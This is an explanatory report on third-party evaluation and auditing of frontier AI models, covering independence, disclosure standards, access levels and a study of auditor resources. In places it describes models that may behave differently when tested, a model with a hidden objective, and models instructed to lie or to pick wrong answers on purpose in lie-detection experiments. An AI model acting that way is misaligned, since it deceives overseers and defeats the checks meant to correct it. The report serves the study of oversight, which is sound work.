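# Transparent third-party evaluation of AI models and its use in regulation

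## What is third-party evaluation of AI models, and what is it meant to solve?

In a third-party evaluation of an AI model, someone who neither built the model nor is buying it tests the model or checks its maker's claims about it. The evaluator may be a government institute, a non-profit laboratory, a university group, a commercial testing firm or sometimes a single researcher. The evaluation is meant to help people who have a stake in the model but no good way to examine it themselves, such as regulators, customers and insurers.

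An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model turns inputs such as questions into useful outputs. The developer is the company or group that trains the model and decides on its release. An evaluator is any person or body that tests a model or checks a developer's safety claims. Outsiders can use a closed model, such as Google's Gemini or Anthropic's Claude, only through the developer's product or programming interface. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama or DeepSeek's R1.

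The developer of a closed model controls what evaluators see, and can fix or withdraw the model if a test goes badly. Evaluators can examine the internals of an open-weight model without permission, but so can people who mean harm, and the developer cannot recall downloaded copies. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar tradeoff, in which open models tend to help science, competition and privacy but may be easier to misuse.

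Most proposals for outside evaluation concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines these as models no more than a year behind the best on broad benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks).

### Four activities that people confuse

In *Assessing AI*, a survey for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US civil-liberties group, Bogen (2025) warned that people often use "auditing", "red teaming", "evaluation" and "assurance" interchangeably. This matters because a reassuring result from one activity is then mistaken for a result from another. The common worry that a model might help somebody make a biological weapon illustrates the differences.

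To test a model, an evaluator gives it a set of tasks, such as questions about laboratory protocols, and scores the answers. The aim is to learn what the model can do, so the evaluator would like a version with few safeguards. A model that refuses every question scores zero whatever it knows. Brundage and colleagues therefore include "helpful-only" versions, which rarely refuse, among the things an auditor may need from a developer.

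An evaluation can test a whole product instead of a model alone. Ordinary users reach a model through software that adds filters, hidden instructions and perhaps a search tool. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) uses "AI model" for the components considered apart from any deployment and "AI system" for a model placed in an application. Asked the same biology questions as the model alone, the product may give safer answers, because a filter blocks the dangerous ones, or more dangerous answers, because the search tool finds information the model lacks. Brundage and colleagues note that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, as developers adjust the model and the software around it.

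*Auditing a company's practices.* An audit checks a developer's claims or practices against a standard, using evidence that the public cannot see. In the biology case, an auditor would want to know whether the developer ran the tests it reported, who could overrule a bad result, and how well the company guards the weights against theft. Brundage and colleagues list board minutes, records of computing use, approval emails and staff interviews as evidence. In support of audits, they argue that it is a mistake, which they call an abstraction error, to test one part in isolation and then draw conclusions about the whole. For example, tests of a developer's public products would not reveal a dangerous model that it uses only internally.

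*Red teaming* means deliberately attacking a model or product to try to make it misbehave. Testers can use this method on a bare model or a finished product, or as part of an audit. Bogen points out that organisations use it for two different purposes. To find harms that nobody foresaw, they need a broad and varied group of testers who are free to explore. To check whether a particular safeguard holds, they do better with specialists, and perhaps an agreed protocol and definitions. An organisation that has not decided which purpose it has in mind may design an exercise that suits neither.

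### First, second and third parties

Bommasani and colleagues classify evaluations by who conducts them. Developers testing their own models are the first party, contractors they hire are the second party, and outsiders with no commercial or contractual tie to the developer are the third party. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI systems, places these three on a spectrum of independence. Most law still relies on the first party. Of the 136 provisions counted in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), 90 provide for self-assessment and 30 allow assessment by an independent third party, with some overlap where the law offers a choice.

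Self-assessment alone can be unreliable even when developers act in good faith. A developer has to decide when its own model is too risky to release while also weighing safety against speed and market position. Brundage and colleagues describe how this can put pressure on internal safety teams to narrow a test or sign it off early, and they also mention groupthink. But internal teams know their systems far better than outside evaluators do, and a good outside evaluation usually builds on their work.

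There is less agreement about what separates a second party from a third. Under the strict definition, an evaluator under contract to the developer is not a third party. But Brundage and colleagues observe that developers typically give outsiders non-public access through bespoke contracts. The strict definition would therefore exclude much of the testing of unreleased models. It seems more practical to count any body that neither built the model nor is buying it as a third party, and to assess its independence separately.

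Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) set a demanding standard for independence in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* They define an independent evaluator as one that can exercise its own judgement and communicate its findings without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies the computers and model access. The evaluator must also be able to run and repeat the tests, and to keep doing so over time.

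Adan and colleagues give the example of a 2025 joint exercise in which several national AI safety institutes tested AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise, but Kenya's institute contributed a good deal to it. The institute built new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation and translated test data into Kiswahili, and its staff co-authored the report. Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya running a model, though they add that this does not settle whether Kenya could have repeated the evaluation by itself.

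### What developers use outside assessors for

In *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier AI developers, divides outside assessments by function into confirmation, robustness and supplementation.

Confirmation means checking the developer's own work. An assessor may re-run the tests, particularly where a model scored just below a danger threshold. Re-running can expose scoring errors or show that results are unexpectedly sensitive to wording, but it is expensive, and models do not give identical answers twice. An assessor may instead review the written method and ask, for example, whether a quiz on pathogens measures the ability to make a weapon or just knowledge of general microbiology. This kind of review will not catch mistakes in how the developer ran the test. The broadest form of confirmation checks all the reasoning from the test results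 to the decision to release the model, but the documents it relies on describe the safeguards as designed, which may differ from the safeguards in operation.

Robustness means testing the same safety claim with different methods chosen by the assessor rather than the developer, including adversarial attacks on the safeguards. An error in the developer's method is then less likely to go unnoticed, because the assessor does not repeat it.

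Supplementation means adding expertise or labor. For example, a developer with no specialists in a classified field might bring some in to design a test. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that this work is less about evaluating safety claims. Under the stricter definition above, it would count as second-party work.

The three functions serve a regulator in different ways. Confirmation and robustness both produce a judgement on a developer's claims, whereas supplementation mainly improves the developer's own testing. All three cover what a developer might find useful, at "the times and depths" that promise a meaningful signal. The Forum leaves wider auditing and regulatory compliance outside its scope, so checking whether a company keeps its safety promises would also require an audit.

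### Where the idea came from

Other industries have long used independent testing, and the proposal to base AI policy on it took shape in the United States between 2023 and 2025. In April 2023 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, asked the public how government could hold AI developers accountable. It received more than 1,440 comments, about 1,250 of them from individuals. NTIA responded on 27 March 2024 with its *AI Accountability Policy Report* (2024), which describes how information about a system makes independent evaluation possible and evaluation feeds into consequences such as regulation, legal liability and market pressure. According to the full *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report* (Goodman, 2024), outside scrutiny is meant to establish whether a developer has substantiated its claims and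 whether the system meets baseline criteria for trustworthiness.

The most contested of the NTIA's eight recommendations was that federal agencies should require independent evaluation of high-risk models and systems where needed, in some cases before release. In its chapter on mandatory evaluation, *Required Evaluations* (2024), the agency acknowledged the main objections, a shortage of standards to audit against and the cost to small firms. The US Chamber of Commerce's technology centre had put the price of an audit at hundreds of thousands of dollars, while another commenter called the cost modest compared with that of developing the system. The NTIA thought the costs could be managed, for instance by limiting auditors to specific questions so that they would not need all the underlying data.

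Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation criticized the NTIA's call for independent audits the same day. In a statement carried in ITIF's *NTIA Calls for Independent Audits of AI Systems in New Accountability Report* (2024), she objected that businesses would spend money on auditors and lawyers that they should spend on AI developers. She preferred voluntary frameworks because they adapt faster.

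In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would, among other things, have made AI developers disclose more about their safety practices. That month he asked three scholars, Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley, for advice on governing AI. Their working group published the California Report on 17 June 2025. The report endorsed no particular legislation. Its motto was "trust but verify", meaning that governance should draw on developers' expertise while making sure that others can check their claims.

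Bommasani and colleagues credit third-party evaluation with three strengths that developers and their contractors cannot match. Thousands of people are willing to look for risks. They come from different disciplines, institutions and demographic groups, which helps to uncover blind spots. They are also independent of the developer's commercial interests.

One evaluator rarely has all of these advantages. The many people who can test a model once it is public offer scale and diversity. A laboratory that a developer gives confidential access under contract before release has a small team and often one speciality, and the Frontier Model Forum reports that few organisations can do such work rigorously and securely. Bommasani and colleagues found that, even for public models, companies' terms of service often prohibit safety research, so people who expose flaws risk a ban or legal action. In March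 2024 more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for a research safe harbour, which would protect people who test in good faith from such reprisals.

### The argument in four premises

Neither the NTIA nor the California group set out the case for evaluation as a formal argument. Reconstructed from their work and what followed, it runs roughly like this:

1. Developers know much more about their models than regulators do.
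2. Rules written in advance fit a fast-moving technology badly.
3. Tests can supply evidence about particular models.
4. Regulators can then attach duties to the models that have shown a risk, and leave the rest alone.

If all four hold, a government does not have to choose between regulating every model and regulating none.

The claim that developers know more about their models than outsiders do has decent support. The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which Bommasani and colleagues cite, scored major developers on how much they disclose, and the average scores were 31% for measures against risk and 15% for effects after release. But Bommasani and colleagues also contend that developers cannot fully understand the risks of their own models. Disclosure can therefore reveal only what developers already know, and testing is needed to learn more. This raises the questions of what developers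 and evaluators must publish and how much access evaluators need.

The case against detailed rules is that frontier AI advances faster than the institutions around it and spreads through many sectors at once. This does not by itself justify compulsory evaluation, since Omaar used the same point to argue for voluntary frameworks. Tests also go out of date. How strongly the point supports compulsory evaluation depends on what laws and government agreements already require, and on whether compulsory evaluation slows innovation.

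Tests can clearly reveal something useful about a particular model. Brundage and colleagues report that British and American government institutes found safety problems before release, which the developers then addressed. Whether tests can reveal enough is much less certain. Anna-Maria Gueorguieva, Miranda Bogen and Matt O'Shaughnessy wrote in CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) that it remains "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure. For example, a model may pass hacking exercises because it is good at puzzles, yet have little ability to attack a real network. Whether tests reveal enough depends on how far anyone can trust the results and, for models already in use, on how evaluators can test them at all.

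Attaching duties to demonstrated risk is the most attractive step and probably the weakest. A bad result gives a regulator a reason to act, but a good result is a reason to leave a model alone only if the test would have caught any danger. The Frontier Model Forum lists treating absence of evidence as evidence of absence among the common flaws in safety reasoning. Regulators can pass a dangerous model or raise a false alarm over a safe one. The question here is how they can act on the results without blocking useful models.

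The argument also assumes, without saying so, that the evaluator will report bad news when it finds some. An evaluator that depends on the developer for money, or for its next chance to test a model, has a reason not to. So it matters who does the evaluating, who pays for it, and what changes when evaluators work inside the companies they are judging.

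## What must be published for an evaluation to be transparent?

An evaluation is transparent if an outsider can work out what the evaluators did, how well the result supports their conclusion, and whether anything important is missing. A score alone is not enough. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) gives an invented example of a multiple-choice test about fixing problems in laboratory experiments. Science undergraduates score 60%, so the developer decides that a model scoring below 60% very probably lacks expert laboratory skills.

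Suppose a developer announces that its model scored 52% on an evaluation. The model may really be that weak. But it may also have refused some questions because its safeguards were on, or the evaluators may have tried only one way of asking. Someone who sees only the score cannot tell these cases apart.

### What a reader needs to know

Researchers, government institutes and developers have all published lists of what evaluators should report. Put together, the lists come to about nine items:

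- The danger that the test concerns, and the scores that would count for or against it. Readers also need to know whether the evaluators chose those scores before seeing the results, because it is easy to move the line afterwards.
- The exact version of the model, and whether it is the one on public release. An earlier version may be less capable, and a version with safeguards may look safer than it would after someone got around them.
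- The evaluators' access, time and computing power. A weak result means more after six weeks of work than after two days.
- Elicitation, which is the effort that the evaluators made to bring out the model's full ability.
- The number and type of tasks, a sample task, and how the evaluators scored the answers.
- The uncertainty in the result.
- Who chose and paid the evaluators, and what other ties they have to the developer.
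- Any tests that the evaluators ran but did not report. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes a team that runs three trials and publishes only the one with a positive result.
- What the developer or evaluator removed before publication, and whether it affected the conclusions.

Elicitation is easy to under-report because it consists of many small decisions. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of national AI institutes, addresses this in its guidance for outside evaluators, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). Evaluators often adjust their prompts or scoring as they go, and the guidance recommends recording each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. Without that record, readers can't tell whether the evaluators stopped when the model's score levelled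 off or when it reached a score they wanted.

Evaluators should also report small changes to the tasks. When OpenAI tested its o3 model, it replaced the multiple-choice questions in ProtocolQA, a published biology benchmark, with open-ended ones to make the test harder and more realistic. McCaslin and colleagues accept that such changes can improve a test, but a reader who does not know about them will compare scores that are not comparable. Evaluators who use an AI model to grade answers should report whether they checked its grades against those of human experts, partly because AI graders can recognise models from their own family and mark them more generously.

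*What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's industry department (ISED), illustrates uncertainty with a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of scores to expect on other sets of similar questions, runs from 74% to 89%. By the same method, a model that answers 87 correctly has an interval of about 79% to 92%, so there is little reason to think it is better. These intervals account only for luck in the choice of questions, not for poor elicitation or a test that measures the wrong thing.

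### Audit cards and STREAM

Two proposals from 2025 turn lists like this into forms that evaluators can fill in. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on the circumstances of an evaluation. The card's six parts cover who the auditors are, what they evaluated, how they did it, what access and resources they had, how the developer selected and paid them, and who reviewed the work. In each part, the auditors should justify their choices and state their assumptions and the limitations.

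Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports on frontier models, published between 2023 and early 2025, from 0 (nothing reported) to 2 (comprehensive). The reports averaged 1.25 for what was tested and 1.15 for how it was tested, but only 0.35 for access and resources and 0.15 for how evaluators were selected and paid. Seventeen of the 20 contained nothing about selection or payment. Most of the 20 came from developers testing their own models, so the question of who hired the evaluator hardly arises. But the 17 also included every report in the sample by the UK's AI Safety Institute and by METR, a US non-profit that tests frontier models.

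STREAM, a standard that McCaslin and colleagues drew up after consulting 23 experts, goes into much more detail about the test. It has 28 criteria, and the first version covers only benchmarks of chemical and biological ability. Graders give a developer's report one point for each criterion it satisfies and half a point for partial compliance. Some criteria concern judgement more than measurement. For instance, developers should state what evidence would prove their conclusion wrong, how long their staff had to interpret the results before release, and whether anyone seriously disagreed.

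Neither STREAM nor an audit card measures whether a model is safe or whether the test was good. A developer could earn a high STREAM score by describing a bad test clearly, and McCaslin and colleagues warn against using the scores to judge models. Readers need both forms because they cover different information. None of STREAM's criteria concerns how a developer chose or paid an outside evaluator, and an audit card leaves most of the technical detail to other guidance.

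Newer templates fill some of the remaining gaps. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) covers unreported tests of earlier versions of a model and the order in which different audiences received the results. It also suggests a way for evaluators to commit to a plan before testing without revealing it. They publish a hash of the plan, a short code computed from the file. If they release the plan later, anyone can recompute the code to confirm that the plan has not changed.

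Developers have begun to endorse parts of this. OpenAI published *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* in May 2026, and in *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* it said assessments should disclose the system tested, its tools and test software, the elicitation methods, the resources available, and the checks on the results. The list omits payment and redactions. Standards bodies are at an early stage. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology invited comments on draft guidance until the end of March 2026 and described consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge".

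### Reasons to withhold information

Evaluators have four main reasons for keeping part of an evaluation secret. The most obvious is that the details may be dangerous. A good test of whether a model can help make a weapon may contain correct instructions for making one, and a full account of an attack on a model's safeguards shows others how to repeat it. ISED recommends that evaluators instead publish how they built and checked the test, perhaps with harmless sample questions. McCaslin and colleagues suggest redacting the dangerous parts of a real question while leaving enough to show how hard it is.

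Another reason to withhold questions is that published ones can end up in the training data of later models, which may then score well from memory. This is called contamination. ISED proposes that evaluators keep some questions secret and compare a model's scores on the two sets. If a model does much better on the published questions than on equally difficult secret ones, it has probably trained on the published ones. ISED thinks that evaluators would have to withhold a large share of the questions to make much difference, partly because developers can use published questions to generate similar training material. Withholding questions also means that fewer outsiders can check them for mistakes.

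Privacy is the least contentious reason to withhold information. Staufer and colleagues would let auditors describe their backgrounds anonymously and as a group, and STREAM allows developers to omit anything that might identify individual graders.

Trade secrets are harder to assess as a reason for withholding information. Developers may not want competitors to learn how they train or test their models, and McCaslin and colleagues deliberately avoided criteria that would force developers to reveal proprietary methods. But the other three reasons protect the public, the test or the people involved, while this one protects the developer, which also benefits if embarrassing details are left out. ISED does not include trade secrets in its list of things to withhold.

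Evaluators can disclose that they are withholding something, whatever the reason. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) gives full marks for a list of the withheld items, a justification, a way for suitable people to get access, and a date or condition for reconsidering the decision. Under STREAM, a developer can omit sensitive details without losing points if it shows them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and that body adds a statement about them to the report.

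Readers also need to know whether redactions affect an evaluation's conclusions. In METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the evaluators state in one sentence that, except where noted, none of the redacted information was important to their conclusions. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that developers have only narrowly defined rights to redact, and that evaluators explain whether redactions affect their findings. It acknowledges that these demands may make developers less willing to take part voluntarily.

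### Different reports for different readers

Evaluators can avoid much of the conflict between openness and safety by writing more than one report. ISED distinguishes three audiences: the public, trusted bodies such as governments and oversight organisations, and the developer. If an evaluator finds a way around a model's biology safeguards, the developer needs the exact prompts to fix the problem. A government institute may also need them to check whether other models have the same weakness. The public needs to know that the evaluator got around the safeguards, roughly how much effort this took, and whether the developer has fixed them, but it does not need the prompts.

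Brundage and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for audits. The company's board and executives would receive the full report, as would regulators in some cases, while everyone else would get a summary or a redacted version. The weakness of any such scheme is that only people with access to both versions can tell whether the summary is more favorable than the full report.

### Can the public trust a confidential audit?

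Brundage and colleagues argue that public transparency alone can never justify trust in frontier developers. Many of the relevant facts are legitimately confidential, and most people would need an expert to interpret them. Readers can also rarely tell from published documents whether a company softened or withheld bad news. Other industries handle this by having independent auditors inspect confidential evidence and publish a conclusion, as accountants do with company finances.

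*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* points out that outsiders cannot assess the evidence behind a brief public statement, so they have to trust the auditor instead of the developer. If the developer can also block adverse findings, the public may learn only that a review took place. Brundage and colleagues concede that developers can now substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that uses confidential information. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial relationships and to publish their scope, reasoning, conclusions and level of assurance, meaning how much confidence the audit can support.

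Brundage and colleagues seem right that some evidence must stay secret, such as the details of how a company protects its model weights from theft. But the more evidence an auditor keeps secret, the more the public needs to know about the auditor, including who paid for the audit, what the auditor could see, and who could change the report's text. Publishing these facts would rarely help a criminal or a competitor, yet access and payment were the items most often missing from the reports that Staufer and colleagues scored.

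### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

A review that METR published in May 2026 illustrates what confidential access can add and how much an evaluator can disclose about it. In a risk report that February, Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its model Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development. The model had already reached the top of most of the relevant tests, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it.

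METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found several problems with the employee survey. The lowest probability that employees could choose was "unlikely", defined as less than 50%, so even if everyone had picked it, the risk could still have been anywhere from almost zero to nearly one in two. The survey's title and introduction also told employees that Anthropic would use it to help rule out a dangerous level of capability, which may have encouraged reassuring answers.

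Anthropic wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. Five of them had at first answered differently, and Anthropic disclosed this and followed up with them. METR learned in private correspondence that one of the five had never directly answered the question, so the accurate result was fifteen answers below 50% and one missing. METR considered the miscount a significant issue but not one that affected the report's main conclusion. Readers could not have found the error in the published documents.

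METR gave Anthropic two versions of its review on 27 April. The original covered the risk report as it stood. The updated version assumed that Anthropic would correct the miscount and one piece of wording, so METR moved both criticisms to an appendix, and the updated summary contained no complaint about how Anthropic presented its evidence. METR published both versions and recommended that readers use the original. METR (2026) had also published two versions in March, when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by the same model. If the original stays public, a developer can correct its mistakes without erasing the record of them.

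In both versions, METR agreed that the risk was very low but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. It based its agreement on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on months of public use with no credible reports of the model automating research. A pass or fail grade would not have shown that METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion but not its argument.

According to the appendix, Anthropic could remove sensitive information from the review and METR could disclose any removals, though there were none. Anthropic could also veto publication entirely, a power that METR hopes to remove from future reviews. METR was free to say throughout that a review was under way, so outsiders could at least have noticed a veto.

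METR's account of the missing evidence is less complete. Anthropic had not asked METR to comment on any redactions in the risk report. But the report depended heavily on unpublished internal tests, monitoring and survey answers, and METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave them out. METR also received only summaries of the follow-up conversations with the five employees. It saw no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on them, but this judgement relied on Anthropic's account.

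### What developers promise to publish

METR's access was voluntary, so developers' own commitments matter. Many set these out in safety frameworks, which are policies for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%.

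The transparency criteria are in the assessment's governance section, where the median score was 20%. Independent checks were particularly weak. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, an easier step than letting outsiders repeat their tests. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company matching the best commitment of any competitor on every governance criterion would score 75%, so most of these commitments have already been made by at least one developer.

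Stelling and colleagues scored written commitments, so these figures do not rank how open the companies are in practice. A company may do more or less than it promises. The researchers also found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear justification, and that outsiders need a log of changes, with reasons, to tell a sensible revision from a retreat. The scores date from December 2025 and do not reflect later revisions.

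A power to order an outside review may go unused. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to hold the company to its public mission, can request an external review of the company's risk reports. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026), says the Trust had not done so for the August 2026 report. Mowshowitz thought it should at least request one next time.

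## How much access does an evaluator need?

Outside evaluators can check only what they can see, and how much they need to see depends on the claim. An evaluator can show that a chatbot will explain how to pick a lock just by asking it. Showing that the same model is not concealing a dangerous ability, or that its developer tested it properly, requires much more access.

### The access ladder

People in the field usually describe access to a model as a ladder of increasing levels. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) uses a three-level version that Jacob Charnock and colleagues had proposed a few months earlier. The paper was written for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence and security think tank in London.

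With black-box access, the evaluator sends prompts to the model and reads its answers, as a customer would. This can be enough to prove that a model is able to do something, such as write a program that breaks into a server. Black-box tests also work well for measuring averages, such as how often a model refuses medical questions. They are much weaker evidence that a model cannot do something, because the evaluator may not have found the right prompt, or the model may behave differently when it can tell it is being tested.

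The next level of access adds output probabilities. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each time it gives every possible token a probability. Suppose two models both answer a question about a pathogen wrongly, but the first gave the right answer a probability of 45% and the second gave it 1%. The models look equally incapable from their answers alone, but the first may well answer correctly if someone asks again.

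Hurel and colleagues class this as grey-box access. The category also includes access to the developer's hidden instructions to the model, access to its unedited reasoning, and permission to fine-tune it, which means training it further on data the evaluator chooses. If a model still fails after fine-tuning on the relevant subject, the evaluator has better evidence that it lacks the ability.

The names of these levels are not settled. Brundage and colleagues expect unedited reasoning and raw output scores even in their most basic type of audit, which otherwise uses black-box access. The label "black-box" alone could therefore mean access with or without this information.

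White-box access covers the model's weights and its activations, the numbers that pass between its layers as it works. Evaluators can use these to look for signs of behaviour that the model's answers do not reveal, such as lying, and to search systematically for inputs that defeat its safeguards. Hurel and colleagues think this level of access probably gives the most accurate risk assessments.

Access to training data, documents and staff supports different claims from access to the model itself. With the training data, an evaluator can check whether a model saw the test questions in advance. Test logs and records of release decisions help show whether the developer did what it reported, and interviews show whether staff follow the written procedures. This access is perhaps better treated as a separate scale from model access. Even with all of Claude Opus 4.6's weights, METR could have missed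 the miscount in Anthropic's staff survey, because the weights don't contain the survey answers.

### The case against black-box audits

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, published by Stephen Casper and colleagues in 2024, is the best-known argument that outside testing needs more than prompts and answers. As Hurel and colleagues summarise it, evaluators can try only a limited number of inputs, and their own assumptions influence which ones they try. Explanations inferred from the outside may also mistake the cause of a model's behaviour. For example, a model that seems to reject loan applicants because of their postcode may really be responding to something that varies with postcode. Casper and colleagues concluded that a rigorous audit may need white-box access and information about how the developer trained the model and built its safeguards.

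A 2025 experiment by Samuel Marks and colleagues seemed to support this. In an auditing game, teams examined a language model with a hidden objective. A team with the model's weights and training data uncovered the objective, while the team with only the programming interface did not, according to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026).

The game is good evidence that extra access can matter a great deal. But the successful team had both the weights and the training data, so the comparison does not show which of them revealed the objective. The game also involved only one hidden objective, which may have been unusually easy or hard to find without extra access. In another study that Goyal and colleagues cite, lie detectors with white-box access did only slightly better than black-box ones.

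### Measuring what access is worth

Goyal and Cen, of Carnegie Mellon University, and Ho, of Stanford, published their study on 25 November 2026. They thought that the argument over access had neglected two other things an auditor needs, which are data (how many questions the auditor can put to the model) and computing power. An auditor who cannot get more of one might make do with more of another. Their method for finding out has seven steps:

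1. Choose what the auditor wants to learn, such as whether a model treats two groups differently.
2. Choose a score for how well the auditor does.
3. Design a probe, a small neural network that stands in for the auditor. It takes in whatever the auditor could see and produces a verdict.
4. List the auditor's resources and pick several amounts of each.
5. Train and test the probe with every combination of those amounts.
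6. Try other probe designs and keep the best score for each combination, so that a bad design does not make a resource look useless.
7. Draw level curves, which connect the combinations that give the same score.

A level curve joins the combinations of access and data that give an auditor the same accuracy. If it runs from much access and little data to little access and much data, the auditor can substitute one for the other, and the slope gives the rate of substitution. If the curve runs parallel to one resource's axis, more of that resource doesn't improve accuracy.

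The researchers applied this to three tasks, using the size of the probe to represent computing power.

| Task | Models under audit | Questions | Probe size (parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate a fairness gap | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 per estimate | 500 to 200,000 |
| Detect manipulated responses | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 per model | 500 to 100,000 |
| Detect lies | Four language models: Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B | 100 to 3,000 transcripts per model | about 1,200 to 30,000 |

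In the two classifier tasks, the model sorted cases into classes, such as "approve" and "reject". The lowest level of access gave only the model's decision. Higher levels added the raw score behind it, then the model's three hidden layers, starting with the one nearest the output. In the lie task, the lowest level gave only the text of the reply, and higher levels added a summary of the token probabilities, then activations at six depths in the model.

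The fairness gap is the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. If the model approves 60% of one group and 45% of the other, the gap is 0.15. Larger probes cut the average error in estimating the gap by 0.02 to 0.10, and more questions cut it by 0.04 to 0.10 for probes with at least 10,000 parameters. More access cut the error by only 0.01 to 0.03. That small effect makes sense because the gap depends on the model's outputs, and the auditor mainly needs enough of them to estimate two averages.

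**Manipulated responses.** In this task, the developer cheats by answering the auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. This flips the answer but keeps the model's confidence about the same. A developer might do this to make a biased model look fair.

The probe's score is the chance that it rates a random manipulated response as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. With only the model's decisions, the probe scored about 0.50, regardless of its size or the number of questions. Adding the model's raw score raised the average by 0.08, the hidden layer nearest the output by 0.06, the middle layer by almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input by 0.05. This brought the average to about 0.69, though that includes probes trained on only one question per model. Beyond about 100 questions per model, more data helped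 little.

The result depends on how carefully the developer cheats. In a cruder version of the test, the developer substituted the nearest input that had the opposite answer. Such inputs tend to be borderline cases with raw scores close to zero, and a probe with access to the raw score caught nearly all of them.

Each language model was told either to answer truthfully or to deceive, then judged whether statements were true. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and got wrong a statement that it otherwise answered correctly. For example, Llama claimed that Bishkek, the capital of Kyrgyzstan, was a traditional dish. The probe's input included the question and the reply but not the instruction.

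Access mattered most, but nearly all of the benefit came from the hidden layer nearest the output, which raised the score by an average of 0.13. Each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. Increasing the number of transcripts from 100 to 3,000 added about 0.17 without hidden layers and 0.06 with them. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

### One level curve

The lie-detection scores in the table below show how far extra transcripts can make up for less access. The table compares an auditor who has few transcripts but can see one hidden layer with one who has 30 times as many but sees only the replies and their probabilities. Both use the largest probe, and each score is an average over 64 runs.

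| Model | 100 transcripts, one hidden layer | 3,000 transcripts, no hidden layers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 0.930 | 0.932 |
| Mistral | 0.849 | 0.883 |
| Llama | 0.936 | 0.915 |
| Qwen | 0.983 | 0.884 |
| Average | 0.924 | 0.904 |

On Gemma, an auditor with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers does as well as one with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer. A developer that refused to reveal a hidden layer could therefore offer about 2,900 more transcripts instead without weakening the audit. On Mistral, about 1,000 transcripts without hidden layers (0.856) match 100 with one. On Llama and Qwen, even 3,000 transcripts do not make up for the missing layer.

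This makes it hard to write the exchange rate into a contract or a regulation. Goyal and colleagues warn that an access requirement that suits one model may not suit another. Measuring the rate for a closed model would require the access that the developer is refusing. Regulators could measure it on open-weight models and hope that closed ones are similar, but the rate differs even among the four open-weight models studied here.

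### How far the study goes

The high scores in the lie task also depend on knowing what kind of lie to look for. When the researchers tested the same probes on other kinds, such as a model denying that it knows the answer to a dangerous question, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, even with the most data and full access. When the lie was deliberately picking the wrong option in a multiple-choice question, the probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than chance (0.49 and 0.47).

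More data made this slightly worse on average for probes with access to hidden layers. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes may have partly learned to recognise traces of the instruction to lie, which would not help with a model that lies for some other reason. Auditors seldom know in advance how a model might deceive, so 0.67 is probably the more realistic figure.

The two other tasks used tiny models, with fewer than 900 parameters each, on artificial data. The audits were also simulated, using probes that learned from hundreds or thousands of examples labeled with the correct answers, which real auditors rarely have. The scores are a lower bound on what an auditor could achieve with the same resources, since a better method might extract more from them. For instance, a human auditor can follow up on a suspicious answer, while these probes used a fixed set of questions.

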